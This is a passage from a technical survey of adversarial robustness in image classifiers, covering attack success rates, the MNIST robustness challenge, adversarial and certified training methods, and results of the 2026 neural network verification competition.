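These distances explain why attacks on undefended MNIST networks nearly always succeed at ε = 0.3. That radius is more than twice the average distance to the nearest wrong label, and it also exceeds the average distance to the farthest one.

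### Success rates on recent networks

Ordinary training still gives the same result. *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares its proposed defence with undefended networks. The table gives the accuracy of the undefended networks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and BIM is essentially PGD without the random start.

| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | No attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
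|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.20% | 13.59% | 0.69% | 0.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 92.24% | 15.56% | 5.39% | 5.27% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 96.09% | 34.38% | 5.67% | 8.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 74.01% | 16.16% | 9.06% | 8.32% |

On MNIST, PGD's success rate was 99.3%. On the colour images, the attacks left 5% to 9% of images correctly classified, but they took only ten steps of ε/10. That is too few to cross the ε-ball from a random start near one edge, which may be why PGD did worse than BIM on SVHN. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a perturbation of less than ε/3 on an average CIFAR-10 image, so a longer search would probably find adversarial examples for most of the remaining images.

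A weak attack can make similar networks look very different. At ε = 0.3, FGSM left 13.59% accuracy on this MNIST network and 1.72% on the one that Hummel and colleagues tested. The stronger PGD attack left 0.67% and 0.41%, respectively.

Attackers without access to the weights also succeed often, but their results vary much more. Djilani and colleagues ran 13 black-box attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, at a radius of 4/255. Eleven succeeded on more than 40% of images, and the best reached 90.11%. None reached 17% on an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

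The success rate of a transfer attack depends heavily on the substitute network used to build it. One such attack, GHOST, succeeded on 49.36% of images against the undefended ResNet-50 when its substitute had ordinary training, and on 17.95% when the substitute was adversarially trained. Across all the attacks in this comparison, success rates averaged 35 percentage points higher with ordinarily trained substitutes than with adversarially trained ones.

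### How success rises with the radius

For a single input, a perfect attack fails at every radius below the critical ε, which is 1.25 in the running example, and succeeds at every radius above it. For a test set, its success rate at a given radius is the share of correctly classified images whose critical ε is at most that radius. Plotting the rate against the radius therefore gives the distribution of critical ε.

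A real attack gives a lower limit on this curve. Hummel and colleagues measured accuracy at six radii, which corresponds to these success rates:

| ε | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| 0.10 | 14.2% | 23.8% |
| 0.15 | 39.0% | 67.1% |
| 0.20 | 71.7% | 93.9% |
| 0.30 | 98.3% | 99.6% |

PGD reaches 50% at a radius of about 0.13 and FGSM at about 0.17, both interpolated between measured points. PGD's random start had almost no effect on average accuracy. Across five sets of starting points, accuracy at ε = 0.15 ranged from 32.36% to 32.54%.

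### The distribution of critical ε

A complete verifier can measure the curve itself. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, does this for 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training. It uses the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, except those that a network misclassified.

For each image, the search used a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399. A proof of robustness at one radius also holds at all smaller radii, and a counterexample rules out robustness at all larger ones, so about 12 queries per image were enough. The search ran two queries at once and stopped either one as soon as the other's result made it unnecessary. Each image still took nearly two hours on average. In 2.6% of cases, a timeout or similar error left the largest radius proved robust and the smallest radius with a counterexample more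 than one grid step apart.

Ranking networks by their robustness at a single radius can be misleading. At ε = 0.012, all the training images were robust on the network called net, and 93% were robust on relu_4_1024. At ε = 0.04, the order reversed, with 49% robust on net and 66% on relu_4_1024.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found no significant departure from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the critical ε follows a bell curve. With at most 100 images per network, the test could easily have missed moderate departures. If the logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation s, the success rate of a perfect attack at radius ε is

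Φ((ln ε − μ)/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose half the images have a critical ε below 0.05 and s is 0.5. The success rate is then 8% at a radius of 0.025, 50% at 0.05, 92% at 0.1 and more than 99.9% at 0.3. Most of the rise takes place within a factor of four, and a test at 0.3 would miss all of it.

How fragile an image is depends partly on the image and partly on the network. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by critical ε on each network and compared the rankings. The correlation between pairs of networks' rankings averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 means identical rankings. Networks with similar architectures tended to produce more similar rankings.

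This kind of measurement soon becomes impractical for other networks. The team gave α,β-CROWN an hour per query on older graphics cards. On a small undefended convolutional MNIST network, the interval containing the critical ε included unanswered queries for 76% of test images. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, α,β-CROWN could not answer a query at any radius for 30% of the images.

### How close attacks come to the true minimum

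A complete verifier can also check whether an attack has found the nearest counterexample. Carlini, Katz and colleagues combined Carlini and Wagner's attack with Reluplex in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). The attack supplied a first counterexample, whose distance from the original input was an upper bound on the minimum distance. Reluplex then searched for a counterexample within half that distance. Finding one lowered the upper bound, and proving that none existed raised the lower bound. The search was repeated until the bounds were within 0.001 of each other.

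The experiment used ten MNIST images and all nine wrong labels for each, for a total of 90 searches. The undefended network had only 72 hidden neurons because Reluplex could not handle much larger ones. In the ℓ∞ norm, 38 of the 90 searches finished. In these, the attack's adversarial examples were an average of 0.042 from the original images, and the true minimum distance averaged 0.038. The average improvement over the attack per search was 11.6%.

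The unfinished searches started from larger distances, about 0.078 on average, so the 11.6% applies to the easier cases. Measurements in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels, were even harder because they required an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. Only six of these searches finished.

In many cases, the attack missed by much more than the average, and the nearest counterexample was 30% or 40% closer than the one it had found. The gradient had led the attack to a local minimum farther away. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards the true minimum, the same attack found it. Moving the image in random directions helped little. When the attack did badly for one wrong label, it often did badly for the others on the same image.

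Such errors affect the success rate only at certain radii. If the nearest counterexample is at distance 0.038 and the attack finds one at 0.042, the attack misses an existing counterexample at radii between those two values. At all other radii, including ε = 0.3, its result is correct.

### What a rate near 100% establishes

If an attack has a success rate of 99%, at least 99% of the correctly classified images are not robust at that radius, and a better verifier cannot change this. The results above are therefore strong evidence that ordinary training does not produce robustness at ε = 0.3 on MNIST or at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They do not show that undefended networks lack robustness at every radius. For one ordinary network, the verifier proved every tested training image robust at 0.012, so no attack could have succeeded on those images at that radius.

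Success rates near 100% are weak evidence of which attack is better. On the MNIST network of Wang and colleagues, the success counts of BIM and PGD at ε = 0.3 differed by two images out of 10,000. Attacks are much easier to tell apart at smaller radii. The success rates of FGSM and PGD differed by about one percentage point at ε = 0.3 and by 28 points at ε = 0.15.

The most direct test of an attack is to compare it with a complete verifier and measure how often the attack finds a counterexample when one exists. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake determined whether each test image had a counterexample on a network trained with a certified defense. PGD found counterexamples for 89% of the images that had them.

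Attacks that all succeed can also be compared by speed, but only if they run under the same conditions. Carlini and Wagner declined to publish exact times because some programs ran hundreds of searches at once on a graphics processor and others did not. Running searches in parallel could alone make an attack 10 to 100 times as fast. They reported that no attack took more than a few minutes per image. By comparison, Bosman and colleagues needed nearly two hours to find the critical ε of one image with a complete verifier.

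### Why ordinary training leaves networks fragile

An early idea was that networks are so irregular that they have "blind spots", small pockets of wrong answers between the training examples. The rival explanation is that networks are too close to linear. If the margin were exactly linear around x, the critical ε in the ℓ∞ norm would be

m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖₁

where the denominator adds up the absolute slopes for all inputs. In the earlier example of 784 pixels with slopes of 0.01, a margin of 1 would give a critical ε of 1/7.84, or about 0.13.

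In the running example, the formula is exact at (0.1, 0). The margin there is 2.3 and the slopes add up to 2, so the formula predicts a distance of 2.3/2 = 1.15, which matches the nearest counterexample at (1.25, 0). At (−0.5, 0), all slopes are zero, so the formula predicts no counterexample at any distance, although there is one 1.5 away at (1, 1.5).

Real networks are also close to linear only near a given input. This fits the results of Hummel and colleagues, where FGSM and PGD perform almost equally at a radius of 0.02 and very differently at 0.15. For 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's score changed almost linearly along the straight line from the image to its counterexample, with a correlation above 0.9. However, a gradient attack tends to choose directions in which the score rises steadily, which weakens this evidence of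 linearity.

Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why training produces slopes that an attacker can exploit. According to the theory of non-robust features, networks learn both patterns that people can see and imperceptible ones that still help predict the label. Ordinary training rewards both, and attacks change the imperceptible ones.

Several results fit this theory. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked the first. As they required the first network to be more confident in its wrong answers, the share of counterexamples that the second also misclassified rose to nearly 100%. Accidental blind spots would be unlikely to coincide like this. However, more confident errors also require larger changes, and the experiment did not limit the radius. Carlini and Wagner also started from a completely black image and looked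 for the smallest change that made the network classify it as each digit. People could not recognise a digit in any of the resulting images.

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference in critical ε between training and test images. If the weakness came from memorising the training images, those images should have been safer. The transfer attacks on ResNet-50 also suggest that memorisation is not the cause, since counterexamples built on an ordinary network fooled another ordinary network much more often than counterexamples built on an adversarially trained network did.

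This evidence doesn't establish non-robust features as the cause, because two networks might also share counterexamples if they have similar gradients or similar boundaries between classes. Djilani and colleagues list ten theories of why counterexamples transfer and argue that researchers tested most of them under weak conditions, with large changes, older attacks or undefended targets.

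## The MNIST challenge and networks trained to be robust

An undefended MNIST network fails on almost every image at ε = 0.3. The usual remedy is to train the network on the worst input in each norm ball instead of on the original image. Aleksander Madry and four colleagues wrote this aim as a min-max problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

min_θ E [ max_(x' in the ball around x) L(f_θ(x'), y) ]

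Here θ is the network's weights and constants, L is the loss, and E is the average over images x with correct labels y. The inner maximum is the worst loss in the ball, and the outer minimum is ordinary training.

Finding the exact maximum is as hard as verification, so adversarial training approximates it with an attack:

1. Run PGD from a random point in the ball around each image in a small batch.
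2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the inputs that PGD found.
3. Change the weights to lower the loss there, and go on to the next batch.

PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst loss, so training on the inputs it finds may miss a worse one. Madry's group ran PGD from many starting points and found that the runs ended at different inputs with similar losses. They took this as a sign that PGD comes close to the maximum loss, but they had checked it only with gradient-based attacks. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, report a failure of PGD on a seemingly robust MNIST network at ε = 0.1. PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts found no counterexample for an image of an 8, but an exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a 2.

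### The challenge

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) then invited other researchers to attack a network trained this way. The network has two convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small patch), and a fully connected layer. They published the training code, the architecture and a digital fingerprint of the weights file, but kept the weights secret. The fingerprint would let anyone check later that the released network was the one under attack.

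Each entry was an altered copy of all 10,000 test images, with every pixel within 0.3 of its original value. The organisers ran the network on these images and reported its accuracy.

Until 15 October 2017, entrants had to build their counterexamples on substitute networks. The organisers' best starting entry left the network with 96.08% accuracy. Florian Tramèr lowered this to 93.54% by running PGD against three separately trained copies of the network. The winning entry, AdvGAN, which trains a second network to generate the changes to the images, lowered it to 92.76%.

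The organisers released the weights on 19 October and opened a second leaderboard in November for attacks that use them. These are some of its entries:

| Date | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | FGSM on cross-entropy | 96.36% |
| November 2017 | 100-step PGD | 92.52% |
| November 2017 | 100-step PGD, 50 random restarts | 89.62% |
| May 2018 | Gradient attack aimed at the best wrong digit | 88.85% |
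| February 2019 | Interval Attacks | 88.42% |
| January 2020 | Square | 88.25% |
| February 2020 | PGD with more varied starting points | 88.13% |
| October 2020 | PCROS | 88.04% |
| August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

(The leaderboard dates another entry, at 88.06%, to 29 February 2019, a day that did not exist. Its place in the sequence suggests 2020.)

The organisers stopped accepting entries in May 2022. In almost four years, the best new attack broke only 162 more images out of 10,000 than restarted PGD had on the first day. Many other defences of the period lost nearly all their accuracy once someone attacked them properly, so this small increase is good evidence that most of the network's robustness is real.

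The 88.00% figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, not a proof of it, and the challenge produced no lower bound. The upper bound is probably slightly loose because the leaderboard scores each entry separately, so an image that survived the top attack counts as correct even if another attack broke it.

### What verifiers can prove about adversarially trained networks

Verifiers have had some success on small networks similar to the challenge network. Tjeng and colleagues found the exact robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network with 400 neurons at every radius they tested. β-CROWN left only 6% of images undecided on another small network at ε = 0.3.

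Larger networks are much harder to verify. Gowal and colleagues trained networks by Madry's method and gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, but could not establish any useful bound. One of these networks had an error of only 1.34% under PGD at ε = 0.1.

Tools have improved a great deal since then, but the problem remains. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained pairs of seven-layer convolutional networks, one network with adversarial training and the other with their own form of certified training. These are the results on MNIST:

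| ε | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Adversarial | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |
| 0.1 | Certified | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| 0.3 | Adversarial | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| 0.3 | Certified | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |

The zeros come from a small sample of ten images per network. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each image and proved none of them robust. A verifier able to prove a quarter of the test set robust would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time. Even so, the certified networks have far higher proved accuracy, although the two kinds look almost equally robust under attack. At ε = 0.3, the certified network's proved accuracy is about six percentage points higher than the challenge network's accuracy under the best attack.

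In the ℓ2 norm, part of the difficulty of certifying adversarially trained networks came from the verifiers. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) tested one such MNIST network on 1,000 images at radius 1. PGD attacks showed that at most 774 were robust. A linear program certified 209, α,β-CROWN certified 672, and the paper's semidefinite method certified 762, which left 12 undecided.

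### Training on interval bounds

Certified training replaces the attack with a verifier, so it lowers an upper bound on the worst loss. The method of Gowal and colleagues, interval bound propagation (IBP), uses interval bounds. From these it builds a set of worst-case scores in which the correct class has its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. The training loss is

κ · (cross-entropy on the real scores) + (1 − κ) · (cross-entropy on the worst-case scores)

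where κ sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and the guarantee. Starting with the full radius makes training unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then gradually lower κ to ½ and raise ε to its target. The target can exceed the radius used in testing. Their best network at ε = 0.1 had trained at 0.2.

Interval bounds are usually loose, but training can change a network to make them tight. In the running example at ε = 1, the interval bound on the margin is −1.5, but the true minimum is 0.5. If training replaced both hidden neurons with ReLU(x1), the margin would become 2.5 − 2·ReLU(x1). The true minimum would still be 0.5, and the interval bound would equal it because x2 would no longer enter the calculation.

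Gowal and colleagues measured the same effect on trained networks. On their MNIST network at ε = 0.3, interval bounds alone gave a verified error of 8.21%, and an exact solver backed by linear programs lowered it only to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the reduction was larger, from 55.88% to 49.98%.

IBP is also fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training. An earlier certified method based on linear programs took two minutes.

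In practice, networks trained with tighter bounds consistently do worse than those trained with looser interval bounds. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to tighter relaxations making the loss less continuous and harder to minimise.

### Mixing attacks and bounds

Pure IBP training restricts a network so heavily that it loses much of its accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Adversarial training produces networks that are accurate but hard to verify. Recent methods therefore use a training loss between the two.

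SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, computes interval bounds over a small box instead of the whole ball. It runs PGD, then places the box around the input that PGD found, shifting the box if needed to keep it inside the ball.

In the running example at ε = 1, PGD finds (1, 0), where the margin is 0.5. A box of radius 0.4 centred there would extend outside the ball, so its centre moves left to (0.6, 0). In this box, x1 lies between 0.2 and 1 and x2 between −0.4 and 0.4. Each hidden neuron is at most 1.4, so the interval bound on the margin is 2.5 − 2.8 = −0.3. This is between the bound of −1.5 for the whole ball and the margin of 0.5 at PGD's input.

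MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes both losses and takes a weighted average:

α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (loss at PGD's input)

In the running example, the cross-entropy is 1.70 at a margin of −1.5 and 0.47 at a margin of 0.5, so α = 0.1 gives a loss of about 0.60.

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, keeps the IBP part but changes the adversarial part. It first trains a teacher network adversarially, then trains the final network, the student, to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original. This sets a finite target for the gap between two scores. If the teacher gives the correct digit 90% and another digit 5%, the target gap is ln(90/5), or about 2.9. In ordinary adversarial training, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother and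 that this may explain their results, but they have not proved it.

None of these mixed losses is a true upper bound, so a low training loss does not guarantee that the network is robust. That guarantee comes from running a complete verifier on the trained network.

### Certified accuracy from 2018 to 2026

The table compares the 2018 results of Gowal and colleagues with newer ones. The middle columns come from CTBench, a benchmark for which Mao, Balauca and Vechev retuned the older methods in 2025.

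| Data and ε | IBP, 2018 | IBP, retuned | SABR, retuned | MTL-IBP, retuned | AD-CERT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.77% | 98.26% | 98.40% | 98.37% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.95% | 93.80% | 93.68% | 93.90% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 50.02% | 55.99% | 63.61% | 64.41% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.04% | 35.28% | 35.34% | 35.41% | 35.84% |

Mixed losses bring a large gain only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Elsewhere, most of the progress comes from retuning the 2018 method. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tried 300 settings of each method and reached 94.00% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 with plain IBP, two images out of 10,000 better than AD-CERT. They conclude that IBP-based training has probably reached its limit on this problem.

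At 8/255, a different kind of network, SortNet, does better, with a certified accuracy of 40.39%. It uses no ReLUs, and its design limits how fast its scores can change. It does worse than the mixed methods at 2/255.

Most of these figures probably overestimate performance on new images, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings. At 2/255, every method did worse on the test set. Training on fewer images may explain some of the drop.

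### Questions left open after 1,000 seconds

Certified training makes networks easier to verify, but the newest networks are again near the limit of what verifiers can handle. The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, built from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Before the competition, its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report the results. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

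| Data and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

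In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 questions remained unresolved. These alone took more than 830 hours of computing.

The unresolved questions can affect which network looks better. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is 66.04%, almost six points higher than the wide network's 60.28%. But the true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.62% for the standard network and 74.61% for the wide one, so the wide network may be more robust and merely harder to verify.

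The competition used ten questions about each network. α,β-CROWN had failed to answer three of every ten within 1,000 seconds and had taken more than 100 seconds on another three.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Certification reduces accuracy on unaltered images much less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the certified network of Melis and colleagues is 0.58 percentage points less accurate on these images than its adversarially trained teacher. On CIFAR-10, the loss is 9.46 points at ε = 2/255 and 19.86 points at ε = 8/255, where accuracy falls from 73.55% to 53.69%.

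Accuracy under AutoAttack falls much less at 8/255, from 41.99% to 36.69%. Most of the loss is in images that the teacher classified correctly but not robustly. Their share falls from 31.6% to 17.0%.

Training for robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy even more when there are more classes. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with IBP on a reduced-size version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, at a radius of 1/255. It was the first network with a non-trivial guarantee on ImageNet, with a certified accuracy of 6.13%. But its ordinary error was 84.04%, compared with 48.84% for ordinary training, so it was of little use as a classifier.

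Users can adjust the balance by changing the weight of the IBP loss. When Melis and colleagues lowered this weight in steps on Tiny ImageNet, ordinary accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the weight was too small to keep the network verifiable.

A single pair of accuracies therefore gives little information about a training method. Kaulen and colleagues compare methods by their Pareto-optimal settings, those for which no other setting improves one accuracy without lowering the other. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one SABR network has 81.96% ordinary and 64.11% certified accuracy, while one MTL-IBP network has 79.87% and 64.54%. Which is better depends on whether about two points of ordinary accuracy matter more than about 0.4 points of certified accuracy. At 8/255, the same comparison shows little difference between old and new methods.

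### Is MNIST misleading?

MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, which makes ℓ∞ robustness unusually easy to achieve. Suppose a program sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1 before classifying the image. At ε = 0.3, an attacker cannot move a pixel across this threshold if it starts below 0.2 or above 0.8. The program therefore erases every change to these pixels, and the attacker can affect only the grey pixels at the edges of the strokes.

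Schott and colleagues made this objection in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018), where they found that Madry's network did not do much better than simple thresholding. A network can learn something similar to thresholding, since a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 0.3) stays at zero for a black pixel throughout the ball. Such a neuron is also stable, which makes verification easier. Colour photographs have pixels of every brightness, so this method does not carry over to CIFAR-10, which may be one reason certified accuracy is so much lower there.

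Schott and colleagues also found that the network was still highly vulnerable to changes measured in other norms. This is unsurprising, because a change that is small in another norm can be large in ℓ∞. Turning two black pixels white is an ℓ2 change of only 1.41, but each pixel changes by 1, far outside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3, and thresholding does not remove the change. A proof at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ2 radius of 0.3.

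A deeper objection is that the norm ball around an image can contain images of a different digit. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance- and Sensitivity-Based Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Florian Tramèr and four colleagues altered MNIST images so that people saw a different digit, while staying inside a ball on which the network was certified. The certificate guaranteed that the network would keep its original answer, which was now wrong. At ε = 0.4, for example, an attacker can fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4, which leaves little contrast between the old digit and the new.

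In such a case, the proof is valid but the specification is wrong. Certified accuracy counts the image as a success, so at large radii a higher score can mean that the network's classification stays the same when it should change. The ball is also too small in other directions. Moving a digit one pixel to the side leaves it readable but can change pixels at the edges of its strokes by almost 1.

A smaller radius fixes only the first problem. One MNIST benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a different kind of specification. It joins a classifier to a second network that slants digits by varying amounts, and the verifier must prove that the classifier recognises every slanted version within a given range. These images are closer to real variation in handwriting, but the proof covers only those the second network can generate.

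### What MNIST is still good for

These objections mostly concern what a proof shows about recognising digits, and they matter much less for testing the tools. Whether a network has a counterexample in a given ball is a precise question with one right answer, even if the ball has no practical importance. MNIST networks can also be small enough for a complete verifier to check an attack's result on every test image.

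Tool developers still use MNIST in this way. A benchmark from the CORA team includes MNIST networks trained in three ways and allows about 30 seconds per problem, to reward fast verification. The Relusplitter benchmark takes existing problems, some from MNIST, and rewrites each network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. This makes the problem harder without changing the correct answer, so any change in a verifier's performance comes from how the network is written.

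MNIST is now a poor way to rank training methods. Plain IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP are within about half a point of each other at ε = 0.3, and Kaulen and colleagues urge caution about any small improvement there. A violation at a small radius is still informative, because people can look at the altered image and agree that the digit has not changed.

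## How the tools compare in competition

Developers of a new verifier usually choose the test problems and the rival tools themselves. König (2025) points out in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that several methods have been called the best without a direct comparison. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) now compares tools directly. According to its website, it grew out of a 2019 workshop and has run every year since 2020.

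### The rules in 2026

Ladner and colleagues report the results of thirteen tools in the 2026 contest. Each question consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related questions. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions, and an extended track had six more with 245. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it.

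The organisers ran the tools on rented Amazon machines. Each team could choose among machines of equal cost, with or without a graphics processor, and ten of the thirteen tools used one. Each benchmark's designers set its time limits, which ranged from 20 seconds per question for a set of sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the image classifier VGG16. Two benchmarks exceeded the six-hour limit on total time.

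A correct verdict, whether "proved" or "violated", earns 10 points, with no bonus for speed. A wrong verdict loses 150 points, and "unknown" earns nothing. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 out of 16 guesses are right.

The organisers usually do not know the right answers, so they accept "violated" if the tool supplies a valid counterexample, and "proved" unless another tool supplies one.

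The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion to their points, with a minimum of zero. Every benchmark therefore has the same weight, regardless of how many questions it has. A single question was worth about 8% of the maximum score in a benchmark with 12 questions and less than 0.1% in one with 1,080.

### The 2026 ranking

The highest possible score in the regular track was 2,400. These are the top seven tools, along with SuperSimple, which finished ninth:

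| Tool | Score | Violated | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 998 | 1,639 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 963 | 1,028 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 898 | 878 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,022 | 1,026 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 |

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck had identical numbers of proofs and violations on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. More than half of the 65-point gap between them came from one benchmark of 45 questions about traffic signs, where α,β-CROWN found 14 more violations. The gap to third place is much larger. On a benchmark about the stability of a drone controller, for example, the top two answered all 80 questions and no other tool answered more than nine.

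NeuralSAT lost all its points on two benchmarks because of penalties for wrong verdicts. Without those penalties, it would have finished ahead of PyRAT, which took third place.

The number of benchmarks a tool entered also affects its rank. Bright, a new tool for ReLU networks, scored on only 11 benchmarks and finished seventh. On those 11, its total was about 1,000, compared with 995 for PyRAT.

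### Results on image classifiers

The table gives the number of proofs, then the number of violations, for the image classification benchmarks. A dash means the tool has no result.

| Benchmark | Questions | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA (MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10) | 180 | 25, 127 | 25, 127 | 24, 126 | 24, 127 | 21, 126 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127, 33 | 125, 33 | 88, 31 | 104, 33 | 0, 33 |
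| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 139, 38 | 139, 39 | 75, 35 | 100, 36 | 0, 35 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 27, 11 | 22, 11 | 6, 10 | 16, 4 | 0, 11 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123, 0 | 111, 0 | 70, 0 | 63, 0 | – |
| VGG16 | 18 | 18, 0 | 16, 0 | 15, 0 | 15, 0 | – |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0, 36 | 0, 22 | 0, 1 | – | – |

The tools perform almost equally well on the small networks of the CORA benchmark. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the leading four found nearly the same number of violations but differed widely in how many properties they proved. Across both datasets, α,β-CROWN proved 266 properties, Vibecheck 264, NeuralSAT 204 and PyRAT 163. The contest compares whole programs, each of which combines several techniques, so the results cannot show which technique causes the differences.

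α,β-CROWN proved all 18 questions about VGG16, by far the largest of these networks. Size is only part of the difficulty, since some of these questions let just one pixel change.

The traffic-sign networks reduce many of their internal values to +1 or −1. This step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which is probably why the tools differ so much in the number of violations they found. No tool proved robustness on any instance of this benchmark.

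The table omits the most surprising result. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. It reported proofs for only 35 questions on CIFAR-100 and incurred ten penalties on other benchmarks. Because the transformer benchmark leaves out images that a long attack could break, a false proof there would probably go unnoticed. The result needs an independent check before it counts as an advance.

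### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in about two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and adjustable slopes with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new". Vibecheck received no penalties in the regular track.

Vibecheck was developed under favourable conditions. Most of the methods and thousands of test questions from earlier contests were already public, and a program can check any counterexample automatically. Bak had also developed verifiers for years, and his older tool nnenum, which runs without a graphics processor, scored 489.3 in the same contest. Vibecheck is therefore strong evidence that experts can now build a competitive verifier quickly with AI, but weaker evidence that AI can find better verification methods.

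### Search is easier than proof

SuperSimple runs PGD and then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered it as a baseline. Running without a graphics processor, it found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs.

Part of this difference arises because the two tools have results on different benchmarks. On the 16 benchmarks where SuperSimple has results, it found 93% as many violations as α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,087) and 34% as many proofs (544 against 1,607). One benchmark of sentence classifiers supplied 662 of the violations. Without it, the figures are 81% and 32%, so SuperSimple still comes much closer to α,β-CROWN on violations than on proofs.

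Most of the 80 violations that SuperSimple missed are also unusual, since 61 came from two artificial benchmarks. One encodes logical puzzles as networks, and the other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples hidden from attacks such as PGD.

These results suggest that on ordinary trained networks, a simple search finds most of the counterexamples that any tool can find, and that branching and other refinements matter mainly for proofs. However, nobody can count the violations that every tool missed. The CIFAR-100 benchmark's designers also deliberately kept some images with known adversarial examples, which are likely to be easy to find again.

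Simple methods are sometimes enough for proofs too. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple answered 149 of 150 questions, one fewer than the winner. Kaulen intended the tool to expose benchmarks like this, which are so easy that they don't distinguish between modern verifiers.

### Making easy questions harder

ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, makes such questions useful again by rewriting the networks to have more unstable neurons.

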